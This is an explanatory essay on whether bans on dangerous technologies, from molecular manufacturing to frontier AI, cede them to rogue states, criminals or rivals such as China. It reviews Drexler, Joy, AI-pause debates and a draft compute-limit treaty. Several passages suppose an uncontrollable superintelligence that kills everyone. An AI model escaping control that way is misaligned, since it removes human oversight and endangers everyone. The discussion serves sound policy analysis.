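# When some states restrict a dangerous technology, will renegade states and criminal groups develop it instead?

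## What it means for a restriction to leave a technology to outsiders

When law-abiding states ban or slow a dangerous technology, states and groups that ignore the restriction may develop it instead, leaving it in the most dangerous hands. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, made a similar argument about molecular machines and artificial intelligence in 1986. The argument came back in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged the world to give up certain lines of research. It is now a main objection to pausing AI development or banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

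Much of the dispute appears in an early exchange on a mailing list in 1999. Edwin Evans suggested that a ban on nanotechnology could work because developing it takes "a lot of money and organization". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for superintelligence and later a campaigner against it, disagreed. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that laws against AI would lead to laws against nanotechnology, "marginalizing all ultratechnologies into the hands of renegade states and criminals". He added that he was "still running the numbers".

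### Who the outsiders are

A restricting state is one that adopts and obeys a ban, pause or limit on a technology. An outsider is any state or group that does not accept the restriction or secretly breaks it, including a government that signs a treaty and then cheats. Yudkowsky's phrase groups together two sorts of outsider that have little in common, and it omits the richest sort, a rival great power that has declined to join.

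In AI, the power outside the restriction is China, at least from Washington's side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowing of the most advanced AI. An industry analyst said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American firms' terms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Yet in the same month China published the third edition of its own AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A government like this has its own money, scientists and industry, and it has little need to hide its work, since it has broken no promise. It may also join the restriction if the terms are right. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the obstacle is any deal that would keep China permanently in second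 place.

A renegade state defies security rules that most other states accept. Yudkowsky had Iraq in mind, and Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, pointed to Iran and North Korea, which were then resisting international nuclear inspectors. Such a state has money and territory, but it usually has fewer specialists than a great power and depends more on foreign parts. It must either hide its work or accept the consequences. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that a few states refusing to let others track their AI chips might be manageable "through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force", an approach few people would propose for China. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, so he has no reason to play the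 problem down.

Criminal and terrorist groups have the least money and the fewest experts, and they have to hide from the police wherever they are. But they can buy or steal what someone else has developed instead of developing it themselves. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt measures that keep weapons of mass destruction, and the means of making them, away from such groups.

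### Relocation, continuation and leakage

An outsider can come to hold a technology by three routes:

- Relocation is work that moves to an outsider because the restriction stopped it elsewhere. An AI researcher who can no longer work legally at home takes a job in a state that refuses inspection.
- Continuation is work that an outsider would have done anyway, and which now faces fewer competitors or defenders. The Soviet Union had a germ-weapons programme before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and kept it going in secret afterwards.
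- Leakage is the spread of finished systems, parts or knowledge from people who hold them legally. A smuggler carries AI chips across a border, or a thief copies the files that make up an AI model.

People who make the objection seldom say which of these they mean, though the difference matters. Suppose ten laboratories work on a technology, eight of them in states that then ban it and two outside. If one of the eight moves abroad because of the ban, the outsiders have three laboratories instead of two. If none moves, the outsiders still have two, and repealing the ban would not remove either.

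Continuation by outsiders still matters, because everyone else has stopped. In the example, the outsiders' share of the world's laboratories has risen from a fifth to the whole. If they succeed, nobody will be ahead of them, and fewer people elsewhere will understand the technology well enough to defend against it. The ban has therefore worsened everybody else's position without adding anything to what the outsiders do. But it also reduces leakage, which requires a legal holder, because the eight closed laboratories produce nothing new to steal, though old designs can still get out. People who mainly fear theft therefore have a reason to want the ban.

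Real cases are harder to classify. The Soviet programme began before the treaty, so it counts as continuation, but Hughes notes that the Soviet Union expanded it after the Americans had given up theirs. How much of that expansion would have happened anyway depends on Soviet motives, which we cannot infer from the cheating alone.

### What a restriction can forbid

The argument also changes with the kind of restriction. A research ban forbids the work itself. Joy called this relinquishment, meaning deliberately giving up certain technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The objection is strongest against research bans, since they give scientists a reason to leave and stop the restricting states from learning things they may need. Hughes points out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hold back vaccines and detectors for those diseases. Barnett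 describes a narrower ban, an agreement under which states prohibit training AI models with more than a set amount of computing, restrict research that would undermine that limit, and let people keep using existing models.

A moratorium stops work for a time or until some condition is met, and if the condition is never met, it is a ban. The ETC Group, a technology watchdog, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until someone had investigated the safety questions. Whether a rival catches up during a moratorium depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the lead. A state three years ahead of its nearest rival can stop for one year and still be in front.

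Limits on use rule out certain applications of a technology but let countries keep the technology itself. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how this would work. A country that ignored such a rule might gain an advantage in battle, but it would not gain a monopoly on the technology, because the countries that obeyed would keep their machines and engineers.

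States that impose an export control keep developing the technology but refuse to supply it to others, so they give up only sales. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei paired his proposed slowdown with a request that Washington withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The objection that a restriction leaves the field to outsiders makes little sense for export controls, because the restricting states are still in the field. The main risks are that the technology leaks or that the refused customer learns to make its own.

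Licensing allows work on a technology, but only by approved people or in approved forms. A scheme for nanotechnology on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, would separate experimental devices from approved products. Once a product had passed inspection, it could become cheap and abundant, and most people would then have no motive to break the rules. A whole field is unlikely to move abroad under licensing. The outsiders to worry about are people who work without a licence or steal from someone who has one.

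### Molecular manufacturing and frontier AI

Two technologies come up repeatedly in this argument. One of them, molecular manufacturing, does not exist. It is a proposed way to build products using machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making foundation, that arrays of tiny devices would do this by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. His 1986 book centred on the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. He later emphasised the nanofactory, a desktop-scale factory with many such machines fixed inside it.

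The speeds he proposed explain the alarm. In *Nanosystems*, his technical book on the subject, he calculated that these systems could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and that production systems could double their own capital stock in the same time. If the figure is right, and there is enough energy and raw material, one factory could double eight times in a day and become 256.

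Open Philanthropy described several dangers in its review of the field. A country, or perhaps a small group, could make new weapons quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base; the foundation guessed at drones, and at centrifuges for enriching uranium. Countries might enter an arms race, or one might use force to keep another from developing the technology. The best-known fear is "grey goo", in which machines that copy themselves in the open consume the living world. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial plants could "out-compete real plants", a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler holds that grey goo could happen only by deliberate design, and he ranks other dangers ahead of it.

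Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible.

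Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes these systems from those made for one narrow task. Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Training takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Running a finished model takes far less. Barnett puts the number of chips at 10,000 to 100,000 for training a frontier model and only a few for running a copy. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The largest of these models have about a terabyte of weights, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

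Some people want to restrict frontier AI because of what criminals or armies might do with it, and others because they think its makers could lose control of it. In a post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to act before another warning shot.

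What a ban could do depends on whether the technology already exists. Molecular manufacturing does not, so there are no finished machines to steal, and the whole dispute is over who might build the first. A ban on more powerful AI would begin when the world already has the chips, the researchers and many copies of fairly capable models, and outsiders already have some of these.

### Where the views part

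If outsiders mostly carry on as before, or lose interest when the leading countries do, rather than taking up what others give up, a restriction does much less harm than its opponents fear. Past bans on weapons and research give some evidence on how outsiders respond, though none of them dealt with a technology quite like these two.

A state or group may also want a technology but be unable to make it. Evans's remark about money and organisation was about ability, and it could be true of a terrorist group, doubtful of a renegade state and plainly false of China.

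Whether a restriction leaves a technology to outsiders also depends on whether anyone can detect and stop them. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Detection therefore matters well before anyone cheats, because states that doubt cheating would be detected may never sign an agreement.

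Finally, a ban that only some countries obey could weaken their defences. Hughes thought that a comprehensive ban on nanotechnology or robotics would keep them from preparing for weapons made by countries that did not obey it. A supporter of bans can accept this and still ask how much the forbidden research would have improved defence, and whether it would have armed attackers before it helped defenders.

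## The case that bans hand the technology to the worst actors

Drexler assumed that somebody would eventually build assemblers. He thought that the democracies were ahead, and that the first to succeed, which he called the leading force, would probably answer to a government or a group of governments. In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), he asked whether the democracies could escape the dangers of nanotechnology and AI by giving up the research. Scientists could refuse to do it, individual countries could ban it, all countries could agree to ban it, or one power could suppress it everywhere by force. He expected all of these to fail, and he thought that a successful ban in the democracies alone would be a disaster.

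### Drexler's four ways of stopping

Refraining from dangerous research is easy but does little to prevent it. Drexler remarked that most people already refrain, because most people are not researchers, and that anyone who refuses leaves the work to others. The law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) recounts in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that Drexler at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead, but changed his mind when he realised that other people could have the same idea. The physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

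Drexler used "local suppression" to mean any law that binds less than the whole world, so even an alliance counts as local. A popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power. Its greatest success would therefore "merely open the way for a more repressive state" to take the lead. On this view, the harm grows with the movement's success until the success is total. A campaign that won over every democracy and no dictatorship would be far worse than one that got nowhere, which would waste its members' efforts and make enemies of researchers who shared their worries.

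He thought nuclear bombs were different. A country that gave them up might still resist an invader, he argued, because bombs can destroy armies but cannot occupy territory or govern people. Replicating machines and advanced AI could do both, so an aggressor could use them to rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis". He also saw why local bans would tempt people. A town that stops a local polluter gets cleaner air, and a local ban on a global danger looks similar.

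He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but gave two reasons why it would not work either. One was that negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets work on them apart from most other national activities. But ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Each step brings medical, military or economic gains, so every government would have to give up some of these gains wherever the line was drawn.

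Drexler's other reason was that inspectors could not see the work. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspection can limit the size of a secret nuclear force and hence its strength. Replicators would be microscopic, and AI software has no bulk at all. A laboratory might be close to a decisive breakthrough without anyone outside knowing, and in the long run so might "some hacker in a basement". Drexler was claiming that the work is easy to hide and that a small amount of hidden work is enough. If more were needed, inspection could still succeed even if it missed some of the work.

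He wrote this long before anyone trained AI models on warehouses full of chips. Nobody could fit that hardware in a basement, but they could keep a stolen copy of the finished model there.

Suppression by force runs into the same difficulty. Threats would not be enough, because the power making them could not tell whether anyone had complied. It would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons. It would then have to give up its own research, with nobody left to force it to, and monitor the whole world indefinitely. If the monitoring failed, a threat would emerge in secret, and the suppression would have prevented open work on defences.

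Drexler argued in chapter 11 that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Defenders therefore need a head start, and a ban takes that away. He proposed that the leading force use the new technology to build automated defences, which he called active shields.

He did not advocate an all-out race, though, because he thought a secret programme of that kind would leak and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. He wanted the democracies to keep a large enough lead to proceed cautiously, and to look as unthreatening as they could while they did so. He even wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay". So a person can accept all his objections to bans and still support slowing down for a particular purpose.

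### The replies to Bill Joy

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. His critics adopted much of Drexler's argument, but with the Soviet Union gone, they worried about terrorists and rogue states instead.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 1998 conversation with Joy had prompted Joy's unease, replied that giving up whole fields would push the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave all the expertise with less responsible practitioners such as terrorists. He also thought nobody could single out nanotechnology for a ban, because many unconnected projects are making machines smaller and nanotechnology is where that general trend leads. But he was willing to give up particular designs, including machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

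In a June 2000 interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle says that relinquishment is not effective unless it is 100 per cent effective. If it is 99.99 per cent effective, he says, the 0.01 per cent who ignore such appeals will develop the technology. These figures are illustrative, not measured. His argument is that a ban stops only the people who obey it, and they are probably the careful ones. The argument covers who would develop the technology but not how long they would take.

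Reynolds and Kopel (2000) made a stronger claim than Merkle in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, an essay on the website of Dave Kopel, a writer at a Colorado think tank called the Independence Institute. They argued that outlawing nanotechnology would give outlaws "an additional incentive" to develop it. In their argument, outsiders work harder after everyone else stops, rather than carrying on as before as Merkle assumed, because they could now gain a monopoly.

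Reynolds and Kopel used the Soviet germ-weapons programme as evidence. Before the Biological Weapons Convention, they wrote, it had more or less kept pace with the American programme, and both governments gave the work low priority. They argued that the treaty caused the later Soviet expansion, because the Soviet Union expected the Americans to comply and saw a chance to gain a decisive advantage. They expected terrorists to exploit a ban on nanotechnology in the same way, since terrorists could pursue it on small budgets in places that are hard to spot.

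Extending the argument from the Soviet Union to terrorists is doubtful. A superpower gains a great deal when its only rival disarms. A terrorist group never expected to match a superpower's laboratories, so it is hard to see why it would try harder because they had closed, unless it thought its victims' defences would now be weaker. The essay also ends with something of a concession, noting that nobody used these weapons and crediting political and cultural restraints. If that is right, a state can hold a terrible weapon that its rivals have given up and still leave it in storage.

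Three years later Reynolds set out four problems that he called insuperable: definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection. The first two make each other worse. A ban on assemblers alone would still allow much research that people could readily turn into assemblers, and only the last stages would have to be done in secret. A broader ban would cover precision chipmaking and much of biotechnology. The main tools, computers and microscopes that can move single atoms, are cheap, and laboratories often build the microscopes themselves. Inspectors would have no enrichment plant or unusual chemicals to look for. Distinctive equipment would appear once the field matured, but Reynolds thought that would be too late. A government could choose a narrow ban that is easy to evade or a broad one that requires close surveillance of several industries, which he doubted the public would accept.

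The bureaucracy problem is that officials would have to approve any research near the forbidden area, which would delay scientists who ask permission but not people working in secret. The perfection problem is Merkle's point with a slightly higher percentage. Reynolds argued that a ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of the research but missed a few projects sponsored by rogue states would do about as much harm as no ban and bring no benefits. He even called it worse than no ban, because those states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack countermeasures. He had in mind the colonial history of the nineteenth century, when steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives gave the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy, and he did not want to see a rogue state in their position.

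Reynolds's favourite historical example, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, was Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets. He wrote that, as an eventual result, German missiles hit London rather than the other way round. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, the act stopped private experimenters. The German missile programme was military, and the act did not prevent the British government from having one too.

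Freitas and Merkle, who wrote that book, reduced the case to two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will mainly slow responsible groups' work on defences. They granted that a ban with no gaps might work in theory. They also noticed that Joy had moved towards their position. By late 2003 he was saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that "the good guys" needed a head start.

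### The argument in numbered steps

These writers knew one another's work, and Reynolds contributed to two of the replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. But together they supply the parts of a single argument, whose strongest form follows.

1. Some outsiders want the technology and will pursue it when other states stop. This is an empirical claim about motives. All of these writers make it, and Reynolds and Kopel add that the outsiders will try harder.
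2. At least one of those outsiders is able to develop it. This is also empirical. Reynolds supports it with his cheap microscopes, and the others mostly take it for granted.
3. The restricting states cannot reliably find that work and stop it. This too is empirical, and it is the centre of Drexler's case and of Reynolds's.
4. Whoever has the technology alone, or well ahead of everyone else, can overpower those without it. This is an empirical forecast about something nobody has yet seen. Drexler stresses it most.
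5. States that give up the technology cannot build adequate defences against it. This is empirical, and Freitas and Merkle lean on it heavily.
6. The outsiders would use the technology worse than the restricting states would have. This is partly a prediction about conduct and partly a value judgement. Kurzweil and Merkle stress it.
7. Therefore a restriction that leaves out even one capable outsider is more dangerous than no restriction.

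The argument requires only that those outside the ban continue their work, even if they are few and slow and no scientist moves abroad. This makes it hard to refute by pointing out that a ban would stop nearly everyone.

The argument implicitly assumes that without a ban, the restricting states would also develop the technology, and could do so with reasonable safety. Drexler thought it would be easy for the leading force to make replicators that were useful, harmless and stable. Others think a technology is likely to escape whoever builds it. On that view, any of ten laboratories could cause a disaster, so closing eight of them helps even if the worst two stay open. Many people who want to ban superintelligence hold this view, so the argument often fails to persuade them.

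### The same argument against an AI pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used this argument against a pause in AI development. Belrose reasoned that the world would never get an ideal pause, so the proposal should be judged by the kind of pause governments might actually adopt. Belrose expected such a pause to leave out some important countries, because each stood to gain so much from staying out or cheating. Belrose did not think the ban on chemical weapons was an encouraging precedent, since advanced AI would be vastly more useful than poison gas.

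Several of the predicted results involve relocation. Illegal laboratories would open inside the pausing countries and train their models remotely on chips in other countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would court investment to leap ahead. Belrose still expected a partial pause to slow progress outside it, which would continue at "a steady but somewhat reduced pace".

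There was also reason to think that such a pause would weaken with time, because the computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A training run that costs $100 million when the pause begins would cost about $6 million a decade later, so more outsiders could afford it. A group that does not meet the ability premise this year, because it cannot build the technology, may meet it later unless the pause also covers chips.

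By 2026 politicians were using a much shorter version of this argument. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but said that losing the American lead over China would threaten national security. Two weeks later Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and ruled out working with China on AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

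His administration did not apply the argument consistently. According to 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese news report, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can simply stop, and that nobody needs to force it. This conflicts with the claim that stopping hands the field to China, though Kratsios may have assumed that other American companies would continue.

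*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), in *The Washington Post*, quoted Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on why falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles. The United States could always have built more missiles, he argued, but better AI helps to build still better AI, so a country that loses the lead might never regain it. Drexler had similarly written that a lag of a single day could be fatal. Brose's company sells AI weapons, and neither man can point to a country that permanently fell behind in this way. But if a lost lead can't be regained, even a short pause would be dangerous.

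The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was ratified when there were five recognised nuclear powers. Four more countries have since acquired the bomb. Three of them (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty, so they are evidence about states outside a treaty more than about the states it binds. The article credits American protection with keeping most allies from building the bomb. That is a reason to doubt that a treaty is enough by itself, but it also means that states can forgo a powerful weapon when given a good enough reason.

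Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, revived Drexler's point about inspection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He argued that inspectors cannot examine an AI model the way they can examine a centrifuge cascade. He also noted that within a year of American limits on chip sales, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei. But those limits were an export control, so the episode is weak evidence of what China would do if America paused.

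People in the AI industry use this argument about one another. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, describes a plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under this plan, the more careful AI companies advance as fast as they can, use their lead to work on safety, and release their systems just before less careful rivals catch up. The rivals in this case are companies operating legally. Buterin objects that the plan is much the same as open nationalism, which holds that we are the good ones and so should get there first. Any competitor that distrusts the others can reason this way, even one that everyone else distrusts.

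### When the outsider is China

The political version of this argument is now mostly about rival powers such as China and Russia, rather than terrorists and rogue states. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled a September discussion *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). In Canada's House of Commons ethics committee, the MP Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty and then, in the same question, whether AI models could defend Canada against "rogue states", according to the record on openparliament.ca. The focus on rival powers is in one sense a return to the original argument, since Drexler's repressive state was the Soviet Union.

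When the outsider is China rather than a terrorist group, the claim that it could develop the technology becomes strong, but the claim that it would do worse with the technology becomes weaker, or at least more contested. Few people would defend a terrorist group's use of a superweapon, whereas the answer to whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one depends on the two governments and their aims. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

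The argument goes wrong when its premises describe different states or groups outside the ban. An outsider with China's resources and a terrorist group's lack of scruples would make the argument very strong, but nobody has shown that one exists. Anyone who uses the argument should be able to name the outsider they mean and keep to it throughout.

China can also negotiate, unlike a smuggler or a terrorist cell, which will ignore a ban whatever its terms. Its answer may depend on what America does. Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze that it could not check. Chinese officials have their own suspicions and see the United States as the outsider. They had some grounds for this view in September 2026, when *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly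 where it is" with Xi Jinping's attitude.

People who accept the argument about China draw different conclusions from it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI may simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he still proposed slowing down. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and a halt would hurt it, though a slowdown would hurt it somewhat too. He takes the argument to mean that democracies can slow down on their own only by roughly the length of their lead.

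A leading country can use its lead to make a technology safer only if the lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is far shorter. He proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

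Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would stop its capability research and resume it if the others did not stop too. Such a pause gives up at most the ground that rivals gain while it lasts, though that could be too much if Brose is right that a lost lead cannot be regained. Irving concedes that getting companies to act on this condition is hard, because evidence of whether others are following will be ambiguous. Governments would face the same difficulty with China, and would have to judge its progress well enough to know when to resume.

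## The case that a joint ban can hold

Supporters of a joint ban mostly accept that if one country stops alone, another will probably overtake it. They want every country that could build the technology to stop together and then keep the others from starting. They think the problems of defining which work is banned and inspecting for it are manageable, though Drexler thought nobody could do either. Some add that a government that understood the danger of superintelligence would not want to cheat.

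### Joy and Howard on nanotechnology

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information. Bill Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither, so a small group could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. His critics used this against him, and Reynolds concluded from the cheapness of the tools that a ban would fail. Joy preferred relinquishment, meaning that nobody should produce the knowledge, because anyone who did would also be supplying people who could never have produced it themselves. He considered defensive shields but thought them about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

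His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. In his account, the Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then copy them easily. This argument about leakage is compatible with Reynolds and Kopel's reading of the same episode, because closing the American programme leaves terrorists less to steal, whatever the Soviet Union does.

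Near the end of his essay, Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He thought the difficulty depended on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were fairly easy to verify because monitors could detect tests and measure radioactivity, and military work was reasonably separate from civilian work. The newer technologies are mostly commercial. Inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, on a much larger scale than for biological weapons, and companies would need new legal protection for their inventions before they would let inspectors in. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

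Verification is the weakest part of Joy's essay. He said that a lot of the relevant work had already been done for the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has never had inspectors. He also said that verification gets harder as banned work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. By that rule, a ban on nanotechnology would be hard to verify, because nanotechnology has no clear boundary with ordinary biochemistry.

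Joy knew that a joint ban can fail before anyone has a chance to cheat, because states may never agree to it. He described how the United States proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, a plan the United Nations never adopted. He quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the plan's sanctions doomed it but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it even without them.

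Joy's 2003 call for a head start is hard to reconcile with relinquishment, since people who have given up a technology cannot also be ahead in it. The two are compatible only if the world gives up some designs and lets approved people work on others.

In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Sean Howard (2002), the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, tried to turn Joy's worry into treaty language. He asked whether the danger lay in what others might do with "our" technology or in the technology itself. He thought no treaty could be based on both answers, so he sketched a treaty for each.

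His first draft adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It would ban nanotechnological weapons, including their development and testing, but leave peaceful research free. Governments would have to supervise private laboratories and pay for damage they caused in other member countries. They would also have to open all their nanotechnology facilities to inspectors from other members, who would give reasonable advance notice. The notice clause was originally written for bases on the moon and suits laboratories less well, because incriminating equipment in a laboratory may be small enough to move before inspectors arrive.

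The second draft would ban all engineering at the atomic and molecular scale, for any purpose. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run the verification system, carry out inspections on demand and, if necessary, refer a government that failed to enforce the ban to the UN Security Council. This would avoid having to distinguish peaceful work from military work, but it would also close a large legitimate field. The US Congress had just voted $604 million for nanotechnology research in 2002, and Howard expected that, with so much money invested, governments would favour the first draft, if they acted at all.

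Howard also disputed the idea that terrorists would continue developing weapons that states had abandoned. He thought terrorists could get a new weapon of mass destruction only by stealing from a highly developed body of knowledge and equipment. If so, a complete ban that states obeyed would stop terrorists too, because there would be nothing to steal. It would not stop a renegade state that could build its own laboratories. Neither draft gives members any means of handling a state that never signs, beyond reporting what they find.

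### Why a state might not want to cheat

Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected bans to leave technology to renegade states and criminals, now argues that even a renegade state has good reason to obey a ban on superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one will die along with everyone else. They conclude that a government that understood this would have nothing to gain by cheating, and would want to join the treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own people.

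If they are right, an outsider who builds a superintelligence gains no monopoly from it, and it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship switches it on.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They admit that some leader may see the odds that way, and propose a coalition to deter such a leader. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said clearly they would defend themselves, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't try to build it. They accept that this could require military force, and possibly war.

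A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the odds. Suppose that a leader values sole control of a superintelligence at G, counts the death of everyone as a loss of L, and puts the chance of that death at p. If nobody would catch him, cheating has a positive expected value when

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

When p is 95 per cent, G has to be more than 19 times L, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting power that much. But G only has to be more than a ninth of L when p is 10 per cent, and more than a nineteenth when p is 5 per cent.

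Most experts are closer to the low end of this range than to the high end. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. They argue that 10 per cent is far more than enough to justify a ban, and it is hard to disagree. But a leader who believes in a 10 per cent risk might sign a ban and still be tempted to break it. It therefore takes much less agreement about the danger to show that governments should want a ban than to show that they would never cheat on one.

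Governments also have to share the belief that the technology is dangerous, and each has to know that the others hold it. A government that takes the danger seriously but expects a rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back. It may go ahead too, on the grounds that its own engineers would be more careful. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but according to Scher and colleagues he has indicated that he is in the race because it would happen without him.

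Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. The example is only partly reassuring, because a country can own a bomb and survive, whereas in their view building a superintelligence is itself fatal. The danger would therefore have to deter North Korea from building the technology, not just from using it, even though nobody has yet demonstrated that danger.

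The argument also does not cover weaker AI. A system that helps a gang break into banks or a cult design a virus does not have to threaten the people using it. They have no reason to fear building it, and the prospect of a shared catastrophe that it cannot cause will not deter them. A ban on superintelligence might limit these systems as a side effect of limiting training, but it would have to do so by keeping criminals from getting what they need to build them.

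### The agreement drafted in 2025

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty, with commentary on most of its articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Barnett is one of them, so their draft is best read as a more detailed version of the same position, not as independent support for it.

They do not expect the United States to gain much by stopping alone, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both countries therefore have to join the ban, followed by almost all others.

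The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of these two countries to lead other states to join. Those that join would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, while reluctant states would face sanctions. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

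The draft limits AI training by counting the arithmetic operations that go into it:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions such as medical systems |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Prohibited |

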